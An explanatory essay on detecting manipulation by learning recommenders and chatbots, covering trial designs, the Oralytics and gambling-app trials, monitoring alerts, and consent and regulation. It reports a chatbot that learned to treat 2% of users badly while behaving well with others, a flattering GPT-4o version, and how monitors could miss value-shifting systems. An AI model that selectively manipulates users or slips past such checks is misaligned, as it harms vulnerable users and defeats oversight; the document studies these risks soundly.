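Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to treat 2% of its simulated users badly while behaving well with everyone else. Suppose a real system changed 2% of its users by half a standard deviation on some measure and did not change the rest. The average change would be a hundredth of a standard deviation, and a two-group trial would need about 160,000 people per group to detect it. If researchers knew who the 2% were, they could run the trial on those users alone and would need only 64 per group.

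Researchers usually won't know which users the system might target, because it may recognize them by a combination of signals that nobody thought to examine. But they can run the long-horizon and short-horizon policies on each person's records from before the trial and find the people whose recommendations differ most. If a longer horizon leads to targeted influence, it should be easiest to find among those people.

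A randomized trial can miss slow changes even with a large sample. Attachment to Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots took weeks to build up, and a political outlook or a reading habit could take years to shift. Adding people to a three-month trial doesn't reveal effects that appear in the second year.

A trial also does not show by itself that a change is bad. For example, Google's users became more attentive when advertisements improved, and a reader whose tastes broaden may welcome the change. Asking people for their views before and after the trial would help, though their answers have the weaknesses described earlier.

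### The smallest useful test

A test of a deployed recommender needs at least two groups. One gets a version trained to maximize reward over a long horizon, and the other gets a version with the same design and catalogue but a short horizon. Each version learns only from its own group. The short-horizon version is an imperfect substitute for the policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition because it can still change people by accident, as with clickbait. An optional third group, with a feed that doesn't learn, would help show which version changed people more.

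The trial would run as follows:

1. **Two weeks with a common feed.** Everyone gets items drawn from the same pool and answers a short survey about their interests and how they would like them to change.
2. **Three months with the two versions.** In both groups, one slot in 50 shows a randomly chosen item. The recommender does not learn from the responses to these items.
3. **Two weeks with the common feed again.** The recommendations ignore all data from the previous three months, and everyone repeats the survey.

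The random slots show whether a type of item, such as an opposing article, lowers clicks now and raises them later. Keeping the responses out of training matters because a long-horizon system may also show unpopular items just to find out what someone likes. If it can't learn from the random slots, a later rise in clicks is much more likely to come from a change in the person. The final stage shows whether tastes differ when both groups see the same things.

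| Does the long-horizon version favour the item? | Does the item raise later clicks? | Do tastes differ at the end? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The system has learned to gain by changing users |
| Yes | Yes | No | The item has a temporary effect, such as a mood |
| Yes | No | Yes | Users changed, but as a by-product |
| No | Yes | No | The incentive exists, but the system has not acted on it |

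The pattern in the first row would be strong evidence, particularly if the tastes that changed were those that produce the extra clicks. It would not be proof, because the long-horizon version might favour the item for an unrelated reason, such as keeping people from getting bored, and change their tastes incidentally.

The final stage needs about 6,400 people in each group to detect an average difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation. If the system targets 2% of users, each group would include about 128 of them, which is enough to detect a change of half a standard deviation if the comparison of policies identifies them reliably. Groups of this size are small for a company like Pinterest, which has run tests on millions of users. The trial's main drawbacks would be having to train two separate models and give people four weeks of unpersonalized recommendations, which many would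 probably dislike.

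## How do clinical trials restrain an algorithm that learns during the trial?

Health researchers already run trials in which an algorithm learns while people use it, as both versions of the feed would in the test just described. They have to keep the algorithm from pestering participants, failing unnoticed or spoiling the trial's data.

A well-documented example is Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles enrolled in the trial between September 2023 and July 2024. Each used a toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. Twice a day, an algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, timed to the participant's usual morning or evening brushing.

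The algorithm chose only whether to send a prompt, as Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. Other software then picked the message at random from a large stock. Some messages told participants they had won a gift for themselves or for a charity, and others gave feedback on their brushing. The algorithm therefore couldn't learn which wording works on whom, which is much of what a feed or a chatbot learns.

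### How the algorithm decides

Oralytics uses a contextual bandit based on *Thompson sampling*, a method that picks each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one, given the data so far. At each decision point, the algorithm's inputs are whether it is morning or evening, how well the person brushed over the past week, how many prompts they got in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The two weekly averages give more weight to recent decision points, from about 11% for the latest to about 4% for one from a week ago.

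The algorithm estimates the *advantage* of a prompt, which is the expected reward from sending it minus the expected reward from not sending it:

advantage = f(s)ᵀβ.

Here f(s) is the list of facts, written as numbers, and β is the weight on each. The algorithm keeps a whole range of plausible values for β, and averages over that range to get the probability of sending a prompt:

π = E[ρ(f(s)ᵀβ)].

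In ordinary Thompson sampling, ρ is 1 if the advantage is positive and 0 otherwise, so π is the probability that sending is the better choice. Oralytics uses an S-shaped curve for ρ instead, which makes the trial easier to replicate.

Every Sunday morning the algorithm revises β using the data from everyone who has joined so far. All participants share the same β, because each person's 140 noisy decision points are too few to learn a separate rule. When Trella and colleagues simulated the trial afterwards, the shared rule produced an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing per decision point, compared with 69.4 for individual rules. Sharing β also limits how finely the algorithm can target people, since two participants with the same four facts have the same chance of a prompt. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, could use background notes to pick out gameable users.

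### A charge for interrupting people

The algorithm's reward is

R = Q − C,

where Q is brushing quality, measured in seconds, and C is a charge for the burden of a prompt. Not sending a prompt costs nothing. If the algorithm sends one, the charge is

C = ξ₁ · 1(B > b and D > a₁) + ξ₂ · 1(D > a₂).

B is the person's recent brushing and D is their recent dose, the weighted share of recent decision points at which they got a prompt. The first penalty, ξ₁, applies when the person already brushes well and has had a fair number of prompts. The second, ξ₂, applies when the dose is above a₂, however well they brush.

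Suppose, with invented values, that b is 90 seconds, a₁ is 0.4, a₂ is 0.6, ξ₁ is 10 and ξ₂ is 15. The algorithm must decide whether to send a prompt to a man who has recently averaged 110 seconds of brushing and received prompts half the time. He would brush for 100 seconds without a prompt and 108 with one, so on brushing alone the algorithm should send it. But his average is above b and his prompt rate is above a₁, so the first penalty, ξ₁, lowers the reward for sending to 98. The reward for not sending is still 100, so the algorithm doesn't send the prompt.

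The charge would differ for other people who would also brush for eight seconds longer after a prompt.

| Recent brushing | Recent dose | Charge | Net gain from a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.5 | 0 | +8 |
| 110 seconds | 0.3 | 0 | +8 |
| 110 seconds | 0.5 | 10 | −2 |
| 60 seconds | 0.7 | 15 | −7 |
| 110 seconds | 0.7 | 25 | −17 |

In practice the algorithm has to learn these net gains from past rewards, which already include the charge. Its model adds separate contributions from brushing and dose but has no term for their interaction, so it can only approximate the first charge. It also keeps choosing at random. If it estimates the man's net gain at −2 with a standard deviation of 4, ordinary Thompson sampling sends the prompt with probability 31%. Without the charge, the estimate would be +8 and the probability 98%.

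The penalty C stands in for the effect of today's prompt on the response to tomorrow's, which a bandit would otherwise ignore. The designers decided in advance which delayed effects count, rather than having the algorithm learn them from the data. The algorithm therefore gets no extra reward for making someone dependent on prompts. It also gets no extra reward for a prompt that starts a lasting habit, because C covers only delayed harm.

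### Learning how quickly people tire

Oralytics borrowed the form of its reward model from the personalized version of HeartSteps, the learning algorithm that made fewer suggestions when someone's response seemed to be weakening. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a Thompson-sampling bandit that handles change over time through hand-made features such as recent dose. The dose feature alone doesn't make a bandit account for the effect of today's suggestion on tomorrow's dose, so designers also adjust the reward.

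Other bandits model habituation and recovery explicitly. In Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, each action a has a state x that changes with use:

xₐ,ₜ₊₁ = hₐ(xₐ,ₜ, πₐ,ₜ).

Here πₐ,ₜ is 1 if the algorithm chose the action at time t and 0 if it didn't. The expected reward depends on this state and on a fixed quantity for each action, so an action can lose its effect when it is repeated and regain it when it goes unused for a while.

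Suppose a prompt gets someone who hasn't been prompted recently to brush their teeth for 10 seconds longer. Each prompt halves the effect of the next one, and each decision point without a prompt restores half of the lost effect. A bandit algorithm that knows the current effect sends a prompt whenever that effect exceeds a fixed threshold.

| Charge per prompt | Prompts sent in 12 decision points | Total extra brushing |
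|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 12 | 20 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 9 | 43 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 6 | 44 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 4 | 36 seconds |

With no penalty for prompting, the bandit sends every prompt, because each one still adds a little brushing, and the person soon stops responding. Penalties of 2 and 6 seconds lead to almost the same amount of brushing, but the 2-second penalty results in 50% more prompts. A designer who doesn't know how fast people tire of prompts has to guess the penalty. An algorithm with the right model of how people tire could work out the schedule itself.

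The right model is hard to get. Li and colleagues assume that the function h is known, and a schedule that assumes full recovery would work very badly for someone who never recovers. Their algorithm did better than existing methods on data from two micro-randomized trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder.

Pulick and colleagues also separate the effect of being asked from the effect of doing what was asked. With one available treatment, their model is

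xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + cdₜ + noise,

where x is the person's capacity to engage, u is 1 if the app makes a recommendation, and d is 1 if the person follows it. A negative b means that being asked is a burden, and a positive c means that following the advice makes it easier to follow next time. Pulick and colleagues tested the model on synthetic patients, using data from a trial about sitting at work. Planning ahead helped considerably with some types of patient, while short-sighted methods were good enough for others.

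An algorithm like this plans how to change a user's state. A feed could use the same mathematics to space out notifications considerately or to find the schedule most likely to keep a reader coming back.

### What the other controls protect

The designers of the Oralytics algorithm set a floor and a ceiling on its probability of sending a prompt, which kept that probability away from 0 and 1. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations. Researchers call this *clipping*, and its main purpose is to keep the data useful. By the rough formula for HeartSteps, the number of decision points needed to detect an effect is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of sending a prompt. A probability of 0.9 therefore requires 2.8 times as many decision points as a probability of 0.5, and 0.99 requires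 25 times as many. Clipping also lets the algorithm detect changes in how people respond. If it stopped prompting good brushers altogether, it would have no data to show that prompts had begun to help them.

With a minimum probability of 0.1 for each prompt, a participant who finds every prompt a nuisance can expect at least 14 of them over the trial. That is tolerable for toothbrushing reminders, but a one-in-ten chance of a chatbot encouraging a relapse would not be. Designers have to remove dangerous actions before they let an algorithm randomize among the rest.

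Staff also checked each day that the number of prompts each participant received was between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit keeps people from being pestered, and the lower one ensures they get the help they signed up for.

Each morning the system scheduled prompts for the rest of the person's time in the trial, and the schedule was saved to their phone when they opened the app. The schedule used current data for that day, a simplified set of facts for the next two weeks, and a coin toss for everything later. If the app couldn't get a new schedule, it followed the last one. If the system couldn't build a schedule from the learned rule, it used coin tosses throughout. If data arrived late or garbled, the system stored them but didn't learn from them. These *fallback methods* kept prompts going out during a fault and spared engineers from improvising a new procedure.

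Pre-registration restrains the developers as well as the algorithm. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register such trials in advance. Because the algorithm is part of the treatment, Trella and colleagues treat its design as something to register too. The algorithm updates the weights in β every week, but by the same rule throughout. If developers could rewrite the reward after a disappointing month, other scientists would struggle to tell what treatment the participants had received.

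The registered measure of success is also separate from the algorithm's reward. The primary aim of Veeva's *Micro Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions* is to find out whether prompts improve a brushing score, and app engagement is a secondary aim. The algorithm could increase its reward, R, just by avoiding the penalties in C, but this would not count as success in the trial.

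### Faults the monitoring caught, and some it didn't

Trella and colleagues use the term *algorithm fidelity* for the requirement that a learning algorithm safeguard participants and preserve the scientific value of the data. Their monitoring system sorts problems into three levels. A red problem, such as sending far too many prompts, harms participants' experience or the data and needs immediate attention. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or choosing properly. A green problem only needs to be documented so that analysts can account for it later.

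The fallback methods came into use several times during the Oralytics trial.

| Fault | Participants affected | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm unavailable for two days in November 2023 | 23 | Followed the stored schedules |
| Algorithm unavailable for two days in January 2024 | 24 | Followed the stored schedules |
| Database unreadable on three dates | 1, 1 and 5 | Tossed a coin for each prompt |
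| Data on app use missing on eight days | 1 each day | Left the affected data out of learning |

Engineers traced one case of missing app data to a per-minute limit on data requests, which the algorithm exceeded as more people joined the trial.

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare this record with that of MiWaves, the cannabis app, in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them. Because of this mismatch, the algorithm gave one participant the action meant for another. The developers fixed the problem within a day. Later, the system's computer ran out of memory twice, so the team added a red alert for low memory. Neither trial's algorithm sent an unreasonable number of prompts or produced a probability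 outside its limits.

The alert levels partly reflect which software was at fault. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the software that collected its schedules hadn't waited long enough and had sent some people blank ones. The team classed this as green, although those people were missing prompts.

Other faults caused lasting losses. Trella and colleagues had to leave 7 of the 79 participants out of their analysis because an engineering fault had saved their data incorrectly. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, excluded 10 participants because synchronization problems caused messages to arrive outside the 70-day period.

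Gullapalli and colleagues also found a problem that no alert was designed to catch. The software worked as intended, but it timed prompts by the brushing times participants had given at the start, and many people's routines didn't match these times. In 47.6% of the half-days with both a prompt and some brushing, the brushing came first, so the prompt arrived too late to help with it.

### What the trial has shown so far

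Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned real effects of the prompts. They built a simulation from the trial's data, removed the effect of prompts in one situation at a time, and reran the algorithm 500 times for each situation. If the algorithm's estimates from the actual trial looked much like the simulated ones, chance could explain them.

They examined 16 situations. In one, the algorithm had learned to favour sending a prompt in the evening to people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. This was unlikely to be due to chance. It had also learned to hold back prompts in the morning from people who were brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A third pattern looked just as promising on a graph, but the simulations often produced it by chance.

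This is good evidence that the algorithm learned something. It is weaker evidence about how participants respond, because the algorithm learned from R, and the designers' penalty for prompting may have contributed to it prompting good brushers less. The simulation also assumes that a prompt never makes anyone brush less, because the developers considered that effect nonsensical, so it can't show whether some people find the prompts irritating enough to brush less.

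Trella and colleagues left the main result, whether prompts improved brushing, to a separate pre-specified analysis, and the later papers discussed here don't report it. Even that analysis couldn't show whether the learning algorithm was worth having, because every participant used it.

The second phase compares people who get personalized coaching with people who have the same toothbrush and app but no coaching. Trella and colleagues expected it to start in spring 2025. BiotechHunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the registry entry, lists a start date of November 2025, a target of 230 participants and completion of the main measurements in May 2027. The primary outcome is the change in brushing over 19 weeks, according to Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*. By 20 April 2026, 20 people had completed the study.

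The registry entry describes reinforcement learning that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts. In the system that Gullapalli and colleagues describe, the algorithm now learns only when to send each prompt, and a coin toss decides whether to send it. The algorithm predicts when the person will next brush and schedules the prompt before then, leaving a wider margin when the prediction is uncertain.

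The first 20 people to finish brushed within three hours after the learned time in 59% of cases, compared with 49% for the times they had given. Within one hour, the figures were 19% for the learned times and 26% for the given times, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The three-hour figure can rise because the algorithm predicts people's routines better or because its prompts change those routines. Prompts went out at the learned times, so if a prompt led someone to brush sooner, the learned times would look more accurate than they were. Gullapalli and colleagues could largely remove this effect by looking only at the half-days when no prompt was sent because of the coin toss.

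### Would these controls protect users of a product?

Trella and colleagues expect many of their ideas to carry over to online education, advertising and tests of user interfaces, and some of them should. A platform could store a safe default for when its recommender fails, record every version of the algorithm, and judge the algorithm by a measure other than its reward. Clipping needs more adaptation. Oralytics chose between two actions, so each could have at least a 10% chance, but a feed with 1,000 candidate articles can't guarantee each more than 0.1%. The platform could instead set a minimum for each broad type of article, which would at least let researchers measure how each type affects readers.

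These controls would not detect a change in users' values or judgement. If the crime-report feed had all of them, it would show readers a normal number of articles, keep every probability within its limits and save its data correctly. No alert would go off while the readers acquired a taste for crime reports. Under the 2026 guidelines by Trella and colleagues, yellow alerts cover technical failures but not *distribution shift*, a change in the pattern of the data, which a system that changes its users would produce.

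A penalty for burdening users doesn't fill this gap. Facebook and LinkedIn already penalize their systems for sending notifications, and companies have their own reasons to do this, since people who feel pestered may turn notifications off. But a reader who is coming to like what the feed has plenty of doesn't feel pestered. To discourage that change with a term like C, designers would have to decide which changes in taste are harmful and how many clicks they would give up to prevent each one. The Oralytics team had to approximate even for a much easier version of this problem.

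Some health apps also reward their algorithms for engagement, much as commercial products do. MiWaves does this when participants engage with the app and its messages. LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, rewards its algorithm when someone opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a grocery store or restaurant. In *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) point out that opening the app stops being a good measure once the app has worked, because people who have learned to choose low-salt food may no longer open it. The researchers expect the algorithm to respond by sending fewer reminders than they would like, and they accept that. An algorithm that could also choose the app's content might get more reward by keeping people reliant on the app.

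Outsiders could judge a product's controls more easily if companies published them. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends that researchers report randomization probabilities and limits on burden as part of the policy. For a commercial notification system, that would mean disclosing the penalty for each message and the most messages a user can receive.

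ADAPT, a health trial scheduled for fall 2026, goes further and makes people's attitudes the target. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's system, which will send activity suggestions to 75 people for 36 weeks to improve how they feel about being active. A weekly survey measures those feelings and supplies the reward. The model includes a separate path for burden, in which badly timed suggestions make the app seem less useful and later make people feel worse about exercise. The system thus has a deliberate influence incentive, and its designers have stated which attitude they want to change.

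A feed's operator could use a regular survey like this as an alarm instead of as a training reward. Each month, it could ask a random sample of readers about their interests and their trust in other people, then compare readers whose feed learns with a group whose feed doesn't. A growing gap between the groups would trigger a red alert, even if every server was working. Training methods that penalize shifts in preference are designed to prevent such a gap, but they depend on estimates of what people want, while the survey at least records readers' own answers.

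## What protections do trial participants have that product users lack?

Health trials do more to protect participants than limit how many prompts an algorithm can send. Before the first prompt, an outside committee reviews the plan and participants agree to take part. People who use a feed or a chatbot have few such protections, and the law provides only some of the missing ones.

An Australian app for people who want to gamble less acts when its users are most vulnerable. *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* sets out a trial in which the app checks in three times a day for 28 days. It asks users how strong their urge to gamble is, how confident they are of resisting it, and what they expect to get out of gambling. If an answer suggests a problem, the app has a 75% probability of offering short activities, such as breathing exercises. Otherwise it sends only an encouraging message.

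### Ethics review

Deakin University's human research ethics committee approved the gambling trial. The American equivalent is an institutional review board. Meyer (2018) explains in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* that a board checks the consent process, weighs the risks against the expected benefits, and makes sure researchers choose participants fairly. For instance, researchers may not pick vulnerable people just because they are easy to recruit.

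The boards apply federal regulations known as the Common Rule, which cover research that certain federal departments and agencies conduct or fund. Most universities extend the same review to all their research on people, but the regulations don't cover a company that tests its own feed with its own money. They also define research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a test meant only to improve a product doesn't count, even if it is otherwise identical to a study that does.

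Reviewing every product test would be impractical, since by 2016 Google was running over 10,000 experiments a year. A review board could instead examine what a learning system is trained to increase, how far into the future it counts reward, and what it is allowed to do to users, then let the company run tests within those limits.

Boards also have weaknesses. In *mHealth Research Applied to Regulated and Unregulated Behavioral Health Sciences*, Nebeker (2020) describes a comparison of boards' decisions on eight studies that used wearable cameras, location trackers and motion sensors. The boards identified and managed risks inconsistently, and showed little concern about how researchers would handle the location data. Under the Common Rule, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study finds. A board could therefore approve a harmless one-week test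 of a more absorbing feed without asking what would happen if the company then gave it to everyone.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires something like ethics review for some tests. Under Articles 60 and 61, a company that tests certain "high-risk" systems on people in real-world conditions needs a regulator's approval and the participants' informed consent. The high-risk list includes hiring software but not ordinary news or video feeds.

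### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. It left some posts containing positive words out of one group's feeds and some containing negative words out of another's. Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words.

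Facebook had not asked these people whether they wanted to take part. The published paper treated their acceptance of the company's data use policy as consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out. It also acknowledged that a private company didn't have to follow the Common Rule.

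Meyer points out that the experiment served both to contribute to psychology and to inform Facebook about its feed's bad effects and how to avoid them. If Facebook had kept the results to itself, the experiment could easily have passed as quality improvement. She expects that applying the Common Rule to company research would push companies to run such tests without publishing them. That is a good argument against a rule that depends on whether a study contributes to general knowledge, but a weaker one against a rule that covers risky tests whatever their purpose.

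The experiment is fairly weak evidence about users' moods, because researchers counted words in posts and did not ask people how they felt. Staff chose the changes to the feed, so the experiment also provides no evidence about what a learning algorithm would do.

### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

Facebook's feed was already affecting people in some way before the experiment, and nobody had asked for their consent to that either. Meyer calls the tendency to overlook this the "A/B illusion". She gives the example of a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. The executive can send the letter to everyone and never learn whether it works, or send it to a random half and find out.

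In 2019, Meyer and her colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, which found that people often rated an experiment comparing two policies as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages can show this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments as such. It would appear if each person rated an experiment the same as whichever of its policies they liked less, and people disagreed about which policy that was.

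| Raters | Policy A for everyone | Policy B for everyone | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half who prefer A | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Half who prefer B | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The experiment can get the lowest average rating even if each person objects only to the chance of getting the policy they think is worse. In 2020, Meyer and other colleagues had the same people rate both policies and the experiment, and some objected to the experiment while approving of both policies. Some people therefore seem averse to the experiment itself, but the averages alone can't show how common this is.

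Meyer's argument works best for two fixed policies that a company could reasonably have imposed anyway. A learning system can arrive at a policy that nobody has examined, so users cannot approve it beforehand. Meyer also accepts that randomizing people is normally a problem when there is already good evidence that one version is worse for them. By that standard, a company could test a feed with a longer horizon while its effects were unknown, but would need to stop once it had good evidence of harm.

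### Consent to a policy that doesn't exist yet

Participants in the gambling trial consented inside the app by agreeing to a plain-language statement about the trial and to the app platform's terms of use and privacy policy. The process resembled signing up for a commercial product, but the statement described a specific study to people who were seeking help with their gambling.

According to Nebeker, the standard terms of commercial products that health researchers use, such as fitness trackers, contain language that frees the company from liability, which conflicts with the Common Rule's requirements for consent.

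The gambling app follows fixed rules, so researchers can tell participants what it will do. If an algorithm learns during the trial, nobody can describe its eventual policy at the start. Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023) argue in *Taking the Person Seriously* that this also makes it hard to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires companies to specify in advance why they are collecting personal data. A system that explores may collect data for purposes nobody could have specified beforehand.

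They add that exploration will, by chance, give some people a long run of poor choices. If a feed with 100 million users picks at random one time in ten, about 100 of them will get six random picks in a row at the start of their next visit.

One option is to ask people to consent to the limits on a policy instead of the policy itself. The designers of Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, could tell participants that the algorithm would only decide whether to send a prompt, that its purpose was to improve brushing, and that its probabilities would stay within a set range. Any policy it learned would fit this description, which is informative because the algorithm can only send a prompt or not send one. A chatbot can produce almost any sentence, so its users would need to know what its training rewards and which kinds of reply its developer has ruled out.

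Meyer defends *broad consent*, in which people agree once to a described range of future studies. She suggests that companies put their research terms in a separate document and have users pass a short quiz on it. This would be much better than terms of service that almost nobody reads. It would help less if the company had no real competitors, since users might understand the terms and still have no practical way to refuse them.

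Greene and colleagues argue that people cannot meaningfully consent to having a habit formed by conditioning they are unaware of. This argument is weaker when the user asked for the habit, as people do with an exercise app.

European law often doesn't require consent for personalization. Greene and colleagues note that the GDPR lets companies justify using personal data by contractual necessity or "legitimate interest" instead.

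### Does each randomization need fresh consent?

A participant in the gambling trial could be randomly assigned up to 84 times, three times a day for 28 days. Asking permission each time would be tiresome, and people who accepted only the assignments they liked would spoil the comparison.

The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* covers trials that randomize whole groups, such as clinics or villages. It says that consent generally refers to randomization, the interventions and data collection. On this view, one consent could cover all 84 draws, provided each draw is among options the participant already knows about. An ethics committee can waive consent in specific circumstances.

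A single consent is harder to justify when researchers haven't yet decided what they will test. In a "trial within a cohort", people join a long-term study, and researchers later offer a new treatment to some of them, chosen at random. In one version, researchers ask everyone at the start to agree to unspecified future trials. *TwiC or treat?* argues that this falls short of fully informed consent. People may have agreed to random selection and to the use of their data without giving *autonomous authorization*, the kind of consent that respect for persons requires.

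Most users of commercial feeds are in a similar position. They may have agreed to "personalization" years ago, before the company decided to train on return visits or let the system choose when to send notifications. A reasonable rule would be to ask for consent again when a company changes the system's goal or gives it new kinds of action. Asking again after a long period of use would also make sense, since the system may have changed the preferences that led the person to agree.

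Even in trials, the consent process can leave out a lot of information. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* describes a trial in which participants are told that they will receive "periodic" text messages over 12 months to support people having a difficult time. The consent form doesn't explicitly state the nature of the intervention, and staff don't explain when or how often the messages will come, because the researchers don't want participants to know which treatment they are getting. Four review boards approved this procedure, whereas in a product test, the people who want the result may also decide what to tell users.

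Al and colleagues report that applications to ethics committees seldom mention the psychological techniques used to recruit participants. They argue that researchers should identify these techniques and disclose them at the outset. A similar duty would require a chatbot company to disclose the wording it uses to persuade people to turn on memory or notifications.

### Whose goal, and whose risk?

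The gambling trial's stated long-term goal is to make gambling problems less severe, and participants can choose whether to quit or cut down. *GamblingLess* (Dowling, Merkouris and colleagues, 2025) reports no association between whether participants improved and how many check-ins or activities they completed. An operator who judged the app by engagement would therefore not have learned whether it was helping them.

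Casinos can use similar information for the opposite purpose. Meyer describes how Caesars Entertainment used loyalty card data to predict which marketing would work on each customer. Critics accused it of exploiting people addicted to gambling. The company replied, "When our customers change their established patterns, we try to understand why", and added that it encourages them to return, though for someone with a gambling problem, a change of pattern may be an attempt to stop.

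Caesars also tested whether customers noticed how much its slot machines kept. It put out two groups of otherwise identical machines, one keeping 5% of the money played and the other 7%. People used both equally often, and gross profit on the 7% machines was 40% higher. The company then adopted the higher rate in all its casinos. A review board comparing risks with benefits would have found that the experiment, though well designed, cost customers money without benefiting them. Meyer claims only that some company experiments serve customers better than others do, not that the 7% rate was unethical.

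Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year. They must consider risks including serious harm to users' mental well-being, and how their recommender systems contribute to them. Each platform does its own assessment, which covers the whole service. Article 34 does not require platforms to show that each experiment's risks are reasonable for the people in it.

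### Acting at vulnerable moments

Meyer points out that a company can learn when customers are most likely to give in to temptation and advertise to them then. The gambling app looks for the same moments to help. But in the trial, it also withholds its activities at random from people who have just reported an urge. Someone who reports a problem at all three check-ins in a day has a 1 in 64 chance of being offered no activities that day.

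Giving participants an encouraging message instead of an activity is easier to defend because the researchers didn't know whether the activities worked better. Participants could also contact gambling helplines through the app whichever option they got. If they ignored or snoozed a check-in, the app treated them as not receptive and offered nothing.

A penalty in the reward is not enough to keep an algorithm away from an option known to be dangerous. Zhao warns against representing absolute clinical limits only as large negative rewards, because an optimizer can trade them away. Suppose training subtracts 100 points for a reply that encourages self-harm. If a more indulgent style earns 2 extra points per conversation but leads to such a reply in 1% of conversations, it still comes out ahead by an average of 1 point per conversation. A rule that blocks such replies altogether prevents this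 trade.

According to *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, the line between manipulation and persuasion is not always clear, so a general promise not to manipulate anyone doesn't settle the difficult cases. An ethics committee therefore has a reason to look at the actual messages and their timing.

### Leaving, and getting noticed when something goes wrong

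Under the Common Rule, researchers must ordinarily tell participants that they can withdraw at any time, but may still encourage them to stay. The gambling team paid US$0.70 for each completed check-in, with a bonus for completing more than three quarters of them. Staff emailed and later telephoned people who stopped responding at the start. After that, staff contacted them only to ask some of them to complete the later surveys.

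Users can delete an app, but many want to leave the personalized feed without losing access to their friends and photographs. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act nearly gives them this right by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Removing what the system has already learned may be harder. Greene and colleagues consider it unclear whether the GDPR's definition of personal data covers the sequences of interactions these systems train on, so the right to delete personal data may not apply. None of these options restores the tastes someone had before using the feed.

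An *adverse event* is any harm that a participant suffers during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Researchers record these events so that someone can look for patterns. For a chatbot, they might include a relapse, a psychotic episode or a suicide attempt. A company with hundreds of millions of users would see many of these by coincidence, so it could tell little from a raw count about whether the chatbot was responsible. It would need to compare rates between people using different versions.

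California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, signed in 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those figures will not show whether the chatbot had made anyone worse.

Some trials also have a *data and safety monitoring board*, a group of independent experts who examine results as they come in and can recommend stopping. A company's own staff usually decide whether to withdraw a commercial chatbot, as OpenAI's did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. An outside board would need regular figures on users' well-being, broken down by group, and someone obliged to respond to its advice. Zhao recommends that significant changes in a deployed health system's data trigger a review, a return to the earlier version or a new trial.

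The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. These audits are useful for checking whether a platform has met its legal duties, but they are slower than monitoring an experiment while it runs. Greene and colleagues propose test environments in which consenting people use a platform-like system. Researchers could pool the results of several small experiments to detect subtle harms, much as clinical trials pool data from several hospitals.

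### Publishing a disappointing result

The gambling researchers registered their trial and published their plan before they had results. Dowling and colleagues later reported that in the main comparison of 192 people, offering the activities had no detectable effect on gambling or any other short-term outcome. They suggest that there were too few gambling episodes to detect an effect, or that the encouraging message had itself helped. When they combined each day's check-ins, they found that the activities reduced cravings and increased confidence.

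About two thirds of participants reported recovery or improvement six months later, but there was no control group for that period, so some might have improved anyway. People answered only 32% of check-ins, and 52% of those surveyed favoured less frequent ones. A company selling the app could have advertised the two-thirds figure without disclosing the other results or the lack of a control group.

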